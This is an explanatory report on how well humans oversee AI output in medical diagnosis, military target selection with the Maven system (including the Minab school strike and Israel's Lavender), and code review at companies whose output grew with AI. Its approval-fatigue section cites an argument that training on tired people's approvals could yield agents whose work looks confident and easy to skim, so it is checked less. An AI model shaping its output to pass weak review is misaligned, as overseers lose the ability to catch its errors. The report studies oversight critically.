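Making a diagnosis from scratch is a broader task than reading an image, because the doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system for this work.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the research. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step diagnostic exercises. The doctor or the AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, for instance a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils that antibiotics haven't helped. Either can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

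A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system requests. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper generates a result that fits the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help with the diagnosis. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning treatment would be largely the same. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the model's verdict on only five.

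MAI-DxO has one language model play five members of a medical panel:

- one keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses;
- one picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart;
- one argues against the favourite;
- one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little;
- one checks the panel's work for consistency.

In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard journal cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the system spent a third to a half as much as the doctors, and that much of the improvement came from the underlying language models rather than from Microsoft's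 panel.

These margins are large, and the emergency cases show that the system is good at more than medical curiosities. But the comparison still favors the system somewhat. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the doctors weren't specialists working together, as they often would be on cases this hard. The doctors' scores also depend a good deal on the conditions set for them. In the 2025 version, they averaged only 20% on the journal cases.

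The simulation also leaves out the patient. A doctor in a clinic can see that someone is short of breath or hesitates before answering a question about alcohol. In the simulation, the doctors and the AI system get only written findings, and only when they ask for them. Every journal case has a definite diagnosis that an editor thought worth publishing, so the cases can't be used to measure how often the system would send a healthy person for needless tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study didn't establish whether patients would do better, and reports that a hospital study is planned.

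The scores of 83% and 36% come from the system and the doctors working separately. They don't show what would happen if a doctor reviewed the system's diagnosis before acting on it, which is how a hospital would most likely use it.

### Doctors with a better diagnostician

In an older trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use the language model GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Experts scored the quality of the reasoning without knowing who had used the model. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with the model took a median of 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, a difference that could also be due to chance.

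Doctors who could use GPT-4 did hardly any better than doctors who couldn't, even though the model was much better at diagnosis than they were. The trial didn't establish why, but the doctors may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression. The model is old by the standards of 2026, and the doctors' habits with it are probably outdated too, so a trial today could turn out differently. But a stronger model doesn't remove the difficulty Sánchez identifies, that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

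Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) covered a separate study that also relied on text alone. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, called the technology "possibly ready for prime time" and said the open question was how to introduce it in ways that improve care.

### More than a hundred experiments

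In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, in medicine and many other fields, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary.

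On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. A hospital could therefore truthfully report that AI had improved its doctors' decisions even when the AI alone would have made better ones.

Combining people with AI worsened performance on decisions, such as classifying an image or forecasting a number. It improved performance on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, but only about a tenth of the results concerned such tasks, and the gain on its own could have been due to chance. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. Wilson and colleagues infer that improving a model may lead to worse outcomes from the combination.

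People may also put in less effort when the software is good. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

These averages cover very different experiments, and most of the AI systems tested are now out of date. Some combinations of people and AI did better than either alone, so the averages don't mean that every check is useless.

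### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Better software makes the doctor's job of checking it harder. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question about 100 scans and gets 90 right. Because there are only two possible answers, each time a doctor overrules the software, they either correct one of its 10 errors or introduce a new one.

If an AI gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, a doctor who accepts them all leaves the score at 90 and has wasted her time. A doctor who overrules 20 without knowing which are wrong will, on average, replace 18 right answers with wrong ones and correct two errors, so the score falls to 74. A third doctor, who can tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, corrects six of the ten errors but spoils three of the 90 right answers, so the score rises to 93.

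If the third doctor gets better software, which gets 98 of 100 cases right, and works exactly as before, she fixes 60% of the two errors and spoils one in 30 of the 98 right answers. She gains 1.2 right answers and loses about 3.3, so the score falls from 98 to about 96. Her checking now does more harm than good, even though she is as skilled as before.

In general, let *a* be the software's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. The check improves accuracy only if

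*c ÷ s > a ÷ (1 − a)*

A doctor checking software that is 90% accurate improves on its accuracy only if the share of its wrong answers she overrules is more than nine times the share of its right answers she overrules. If the software is 98% accurate, the ratio must be more than 49. Giving her more time for each scan helps only if it raises her ratio.

The sum counts all errors equally. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary recall, so a doctor who catches a few more cancers may be worth having even if she lowers overall accuracy. The sum also makes checking look easier than it would be for most diagnoses. A doctor who correctly suspects that MAI-DxO is wrong about a rare disease still has to find the right diagnosis, and generalists working alone did so in 36% of cases like these.

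A doctor is probably most useful as a check on an AI diagnosis when she knows something the software doesn't. The radiologists in Agarwal's study did better when they had the clinical history, and a doctor who has talked to the patient may know that a test result is out of date or that two records belong to different people. She adds much less by rereading the same image, unless she reads it better than the software does.

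### Radiologists' jobs and workload

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said "people should stop training radiologists now", because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His prediction has largely held for reading some kinds of scans, but radiologists are still needed.

American hospitals kept training more radiologists. Radiology residency programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Average pay was about $520,000, roughly 48% higher than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI widely in radiology, employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, up 55% from 2016, according to *The New York Times*.

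The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that Britain had 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed in 2024. The number of consultants grew by about 5% that year, but demand for CT and MRI scans grew by about 8%. The shortage continued into 2026. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article from March 2026, says that a lack of experienced breast radiologists and a heavy workload make double reading hard to sustain in several countries. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, predicts that the workload will rise further as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women.

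The jobs survived partly because radiologists do much more than read scans. They also talk to other doctors, supervise examinations and carry out procedures. Mousa cites a study in which reading images took up only 36% of their time. If software cut all of that reading by 44%, as it did for mammograms in Sweden, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's working time, and many departments have a backlog that would take up some of it. Growth in scanning would eventually use up the rest, and at 8% a year the amount of reading would return to its original level in about seven and a half years.

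These figures reflect the software of the past decade more than the systems of late 2026. In most hospitals, a radiologist has still had to sign each report, so the software could save only part of the reading time. Agarwal's results would favour letting software clear low-risk scans alone, and MASAI's risk scores make that tempting. If regulators and insurers allowed it, those scans would no longer have to wait for a radiologist, and demand for radiologists could fall much faster than it has so far.

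## Target analysis with the Maven system

Most of the work behind an air strike happens at desks. Analysts study satellite and drone images, intercepted signals and written reports, and use them to recommend attacking a particular place. An officer then approves or rejects the recommendation. The work resembles that of a radiologist or a claims reviewer, but a wrongly approved strike can kill people and can't be reversed on appeal.

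US forces do much of their target analysis with the Maven Smart System, whose main supplier is the data company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence.

### From an image to an approved strike

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the steps in targeting. Staff find possible targets, identify them and work out exactly where they are. They discard those they can't lawfully attack, rank the rest and assign each one to a unit that can hit it. After the strike, analysts examine new images to assess the damage.

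Maven speeds up the early steps largely by putting the information in one place. The version used for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Before Maven, analysts switched between separate systems, and some worked from printouts. Now image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in a video feed, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Language models help analysts search for patterns across thousands of these detections.

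Maven also speeds up the later steps. It ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and passes the request up the chain of command. But someone still has to judge whether the attack is lawful and worth making. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

### Twenty people or two thousand

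The best-known figure for Maven's effect on staffing comes from Probasco, who reported that about 20 staff in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000. Many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history.

The corps achieved this in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Her report doesn't give the number of targets each cell handled or the share it got wrong, so "matched" seems to refer to speed and output. Practice targets also have no civilians living nearby, which removes some of the hardest analysis.

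The comparison therefore shows that a small team with Maven can process targets very quickly. It is weaker evidence that 20 people can judge those targets as well as 2,000 could.

It also doesn't mean that 1,980 analysts lost their jobs. Much of the work Maven does was left undone before, because drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and, if Palantir's claim about the growth rate is right, roughly 80,000 about a year later.

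Army leaders also aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people did this, with one person on each decision, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before the system existed. By 8 April the total had passed 13,000, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

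A rate of 1,000 strikes a day is one every 86 seconds, but the review of each target could have taken much longer because teams can work in parallel. If 50 teams had worked throughout the day, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Staff could also have spent weeks preparing many of the first day's targets before the war.

The time available for review depends on the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon hasn't disclosed. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Cooper's statement that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds doesn't show how long reviewers had, because gathering the data could take seconds while the decision takes an hour.

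Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the reviews were too short. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he calls the time operators have to check the intelligence "exceedingly small" and predicts mistakes as a result. He gives no figure, so this is an informed opinion.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, and other totals exceed 170. Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike.

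As of June, the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, Airwars notes. But O'Connor summarizes press reports in which officials confirm that US forces were involved. The reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The building had once been part of a military complex, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor, so an old record of it could once have been correct.

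It is less clear that the AI was at fault than that the intelligence was. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had looked into whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, which doesn't mean they found that any were. It also explained that Claude, Anthropic's language model, then part of Maven, helps identify points of interest but doesn't create targets directly. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

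Palantir's denial and the press accounts could both be right. Software can work as designed and still display a record that is years out of date. An officer who sees that record on the same map as live video may trust it more than he would trust an old sheet of paper. That would be over-reliance on AI even if the software had no fault.

To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to compare the record with something newer, such as a recent image or a list of local schools. Spending an hour rereading the same record wouldn't have helped. If such a check takes half an hour, which is only a guess, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one working day for about 63 analysts. Checking all 13,000 over 38 days would take about 21 analysts a day. The military could surely have found that many people, so the number of targets alone didn't make a proper check impossible, although some buildings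 look much the same from above whatever they are used for, and recent images may not exist.

The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing the findings of its inquiry. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays reporting by CNN. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. By 26 November, the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings. Until it does, nobody outside can tell whether an officer examined the target and missed the mistake, or approved it without properly checking it.

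### Twenty-second approvals in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported a review time for a different system, Lavender, in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*. The Israeli military used Lavender in Gaza to rate how likely people were to belong to an armed group. Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it and did dozens a day. The main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles.

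According to the same sources, the military had checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90% correct. It then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying data each time. But most of the people wrongly selected would presumably also have been men, so checking the target's sex would not have caught those errors. If the account is accurate, the review was nominal, much like the signatures on Cigna's batches of refusals.

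Sixty approvals at 20 seconds each, however, take only 20 minutes. The officer doubtless had other duties, but on these figures he doesn't seem to have been short of time the way a doctor with 60,000 insurance claims would be. It seems more likely that his superiors had decided a longer check wasn't needed.

The Israeli military rejected the account. It said that it didn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist, and that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own restrictions.

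The reply describes what analysts are supposed to do, but staff can ignore a directive, so it doesn't refute the 20 seconds the officers described in practice. But outsiders can't check anonymous testimony, and a few officers may not be typical. Records of how long each file stayed open and how often analysts rejected a name would be better evidence than either the reply or the testimony.

None of this shows how long Americans spent on targets in Iran. Lavender rated individuals, whereas Maven mostly helps find and strike objects and places, and the Israeli and American militaries have different procedures.

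### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify how long anyone must spend on a decision, what they must look at or how many errors they must catch, and it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. US officials have defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because a missile defense system may have seconds to respond, while the planners of a raid may have weeks.

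Like the EU's rules for high-risk AI, the directive is mostly about whether people are *able* to exercise judgment. It covers weapons, but Maven is software that recommends targets to people, so it's debatable how much of the directive applies to it.

The law of war comes closer to setting a standard for the review itself. Under the Defense Department's manual on the subject, commanders must take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, but the manual sets no minimum. Verification could require a lot of checking when the target is a fixed building and there is no urgent reason to strike. But what is feasible depends partly on the time available, and a commander who sets a faster pace leaves less time.

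In *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, Brian Hudson points out that US policy doesn't require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike does grave harm to civilians. Knight Capital's staff knew within minutes that something had gone wrong and had a clear reason to stop, but a military that doesn't investigate its strikes may keep using the same bad data.

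### More time to think, or more targets?

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, makes the best case that faster analysis helps human judgment. He told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analyzing it. If software does the gathering, they can spend their time on analysis instead. CSIS likewise concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous.

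Suppose an analyst used to spend 100 minutes on each target, 97 gathering data and three judging it, and software cuts the data gathering to seven minutes. In the same 100 minutes, she could now spend 93 minutes judging one target, or handle ten targets with three minutes of judgment each. She could also choose something in between, such as five targets with 13 minutes of judgment each.

An analyst who handles ten targets still thinks about each one for as long as she used to, so Cukor can fairly say that the software hasn't taken any judgment away. But if 1% of approved targets are mistakes, going from 100 strikes to 1,000 raises the number of mistaken strikes from one to ten. Three minutes of thought may also catch fewer mistakes than before, because an analyst who collected the evidence herself might have noticed that a photograph was eight years old, but she may not notice when it arrives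 as a symbol on a map.

Feldstein says that militaries use these systems primarily to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour and the tenfold increase on the first day in Iran both support his view. Neither is conclusive, because Central Command might have used more analysts or prepared the targets far in advance.

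There is also little public evidence that any time saved has made strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of military AI in Somalia and found that harm to civilians had increased, with no sign that AI had reduced it. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because civilian harm also depends on other factors, such as where and how often forces strike.

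Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing tasks can speed up these errors. He cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the results afterwards. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. One such feature could be a warning when the newest image of a building is more than a year old, which an analyst could read in seconds.

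Speed sometimes saves lives. AI cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to American aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. A pilot flying towards a missile battery can't wait for a careful review, and a false alarm does her little harm. Speed also matters when the target is a mobile missile launcher that may be gone in an hour, but less when it is a building that will usually still be there the next day. Brennan is generally positive about the technology but still wants analysts who know when to question its recommendations.

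By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Hitting some targets early surely mattered, especially those that could fire back. But for many of the fixed sites, another half hour of checking would probably have done the campaign very little harm.

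## Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies log who proposed each change to a program, who commented on it, who approved it and when. An outsider with access to those logs can see what reviewers do when their workload doubles, but nobody outside the Pentagon can yet do the same for the officers who approved strikes in Iran.

### What the second reader is for

A programmer who wants to change a shared program normally works on a separate copy. When she finishes, she opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add her changes to the main version. The pull request shows the lines she added and removed, with a short description of the changes. Automatic tests run on the new code, and a colleague reads it, asks for corrections and eventually approves it. Someone then merges the changes, which adds them to the main version.

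A rule that a colleague must approve every pull request puts a person in the loop. The review is meant to catch mistakes and give the team a chance to object to a bad design. It also spreads knowledge of the program, so that someone else can repair the code when its author is on holiday.

### The order of June 2025

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

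The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, ten months after the order. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Working more days doesn't explain much of the increase either, since the average developer was active on about 15 days a month instead of 14. But the researchers couldn't measure how useful the added code was, so "doubled its output" means only that the company produced twice as many pull requests per developer.

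### How much of the increase came from AI

Comparing 2025 with 2026 would mix the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would also be misleading, because the early users were far more productive than their colleagues before they started using it.

He and colleagues therefore compared each developer with their own earlier record and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. In simplified form, their main model is

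*log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + β × AI use*

where AI use is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while colleagues who haven't adopted it go from 20 to 24. Her output rose by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the model credits AI with 1.5 ÷ 1.2, an increase of 25%.

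Output barely changed when the order went out. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026 the estimated gain was about 1.5-fold, well short of the doubling in the company's own figures.

The researchers say they can't determine the exact size of the effect. Developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI but chose when to start and how heavily to use it, and a developer with a busy project may use more AI because she has more code to write. By early 2026 there were also few non-users left to compare them with, and the non-users' output was rising too. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

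The model also can't attribute to AI any gain that everybody made in the same month, such as one from automated code review software. He and his colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5, if none of that shared increase came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did. They are more confident that the effect was positive than they are of its size.

### Where the extra reviews went

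The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. If each reviewer spends as many hours on review as before, then by the capacity formula from the start of the report, the time available per pull request falls to 1.5 ÷ 3.1, or 48%, of its earlier level. A change that used to get 20 minutes would now get less than ten. The average pull request also grew by about a sixth (less than the median did), so the time per line falls to a little over 40% of its earlier level.

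People did somewhat more reviewing in total, but the company coped mostly by moving review to AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the order. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the other human reviews were approvals without any comment.

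Percentages alone don't show the full change, because the total number of pull requests was growing quickly. The table applies the study's rounded figures to a company that starts with 1,000 pull requests a month.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A person wrote a comment | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved silently | 500 | 1,460 |
| No person reviewed it | 110 | 990 |

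The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Individual reviewers seem to have done about as much careful reviewing as before. Nearly all the additional work was silently approved or had no human reviewer.

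A silent approval doesn't always mean nominal review. A reviewer may read a ten-line change closely and find nothing wrong, and half of all pull requests got a silent approval even before the order. Reviewers also still engaged with AI-written code, leaving about 9% more comments on it than on similar code without the AI label. But it is very unlikely that the number of changes that needed no comment tripled just when reviewers ran short of time.

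Careful review stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered, but mainly because more changes skipped careful review.

### Could people have reviewed everything?

Human reviewers could quite possibly have kept up with the doubled output. Developers averaged about ten pull requests a week in April 2026. If we assume that a proper review takes half an hour, though some changes would need longer, sharing the reviewing equally would have taken each developer about five hours a week, up from two and a half. That is a real burden, but developers elsewhere already spend more time than that on review.

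In practice, engineers can't share the reviewing equally, because a useful reviewer has to know the part of the program that is changing. But the calculation suggests that the company's review capacity depended on how it wanted engineers to spend their time as well as on how fast they could read. The target counted merged pull requests, so an engineer who spent an extra afternoon reading a colleague's code added nothing to her own count.

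### What flat reverts can show

When a change causes trouble, developers often undo it with another pull request, called a revert. The share of reverts declined slightly after human reviewers began reading less. If reviewers had been stopping many serious bugs, the share should have jumped. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

The revert figures don't show that the missing reviews were worthless. The AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer did, or the AI-written code may have needed less correction. A revert also requires someone to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. The figures therefore leave out security holes that no one has found and code that works but will be very hard to modify in two years.

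The number of problems can also grow while their share stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold. The researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

The researchers looked for a link between AI-written changes and later bug fixes. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, people were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging a change AI hadn't written. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that people using AI were simply busier. The test is rough because the researchers couldn't see whether the fix touched the same files as the original change.

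### Do other companies look the same?

Reviewers at more than one firm face this pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, the owner of Facebook, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the amount of code in each human-submitted change roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and 2,590 survey responses from the same company. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Among survey respondents who had reviewed code before AI, 56% said that keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. The median respondent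 spent six to ten hours a week on review. Nearly half (47%) said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, compared with 19% who said they did so less often.

The survey measured people's impressions, and only about 9% of those invited answered, so it may have attracted developers with complaints. But respondents thought descriptions of changes had improved, and they didn't report a clear increase in changes going through without a review they had wanted to give.

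The evidence is less clear from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

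*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a trend in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. The researchers warn that such results can reverse with reasonable changes in what is counted. For example, a developer who tells an agent to write code and then approves it might count as an independent reviewer or as an author checking her own work.

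Both findings can be true, because a project can review more of its pull requests while giving each one less attention. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found roughly this pattern in open-source AI projects. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 level on those changes, and to 36% on AI-assisted changes. Some of that fall may come from wordier code that needs no more comment than a shorter version would.

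*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents got no review. It uses the same data collection as Yu and colleagues, which includes many projects for which the researchers had no human-written changes for comparison. But in projects with both, 71% of the agents' pull requests got a review, compared with 65% of the human ones. The bigger difference was in who reviewed the changes. Among reviewed changes, people alone handled 25% of those written by humans but only 8% of those written by agents.

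Much of the extra code may also never reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Slow review, slow testing or a shortage of ideas worth building could each explain part of the gap. Doubling pull requests again at the company He and colleagues studied might therefore do little for customers, even if the reviewers could keep up.

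### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention when they are asked to approve many requests in a row. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that it is part of a larger problem, that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who has to approve an AI agent's work step by step stops reading the requests closely. She also does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the skill she needs to judge it, much as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

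Their paper argues a position and contains no new data, so the strength of its claims depends on the research it cites. Some of that research studies programmers directly. In one study, experienced developers who supervised coding agents took shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent's plan described what it would do. Other evidence is less directly relevant, including personal accounts of boredom and a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a language model. None of the cited research follows code reviewers for years to measure whether they get worse at finding bugs.

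Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the problem could make itself worse. Developers of AI systems use people's approvals as a sign of good work. If tired people approve whatever looks confident and easy to skim, training could produce agents whose work looks more confident and is easier to skim, and people would then check it even less. This is plausible, but they describe it as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

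In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said that code review drained them more than before, and 53% said they had less patience for it. In the data of Yu and colleagues, the rise in approvals was more closely related to the number of agent-written changes a person had reviewed than to the passage of time, as one would expect if people were getting used to approving them. Reviewers who became more lenient also tended to write fewer comments. However, a reviewer who had learned from experience that an agent was reliable might behave the same way, and would be right to.

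The best evidence on how AI affects skill comes from studies of learners. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers used AI while learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them much faster on average. Senior engineers may lose their skills slowly, but these results are a bad sign for the people who are supposed to replace them.

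### How often people say yes

Coding agents ask developers for permission as they work, in addition to submitting finished pull requests. An agent may stop before it edits a file or runs a command and wait for the developer's answer. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests.

We can't tell from that number alone whether people were reading carefully. Most requests, such as those to run a set of tests, are harmless, and a careful developer should accept them. But the high rate helps explain the fatigue. If one request in 500 is dangerous, someone who answers 50 a day will meet a dangerous one about every ten days, and in between she'll learn that reading the requests is a waste of time.

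Many people eventually stop answering an agent's requests for approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (on the loop). This may well be an improvement if they watch the work properly, since a person who steps in when something looks odd may catch more than one who clicks "yes" fifty times. But it also depends on how quickly a bad command does its damage, and deleting a database takes seconds.

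### Smaller changes

Programmers have long advised each other to keep pull requests small, but AI appears to be making them bigger. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of reviewers said changes were too large at least half the time, and 60% said this happened more often than before AI.

Some teams now block pull requests above a certain size. Only 11% of respondents named this as one of the two most helpful measures they knew of, but only 18% had used it or seen it used. The survey measured opinions, and none of these studies tests whether a size limit helps reviewers catch more bugs.

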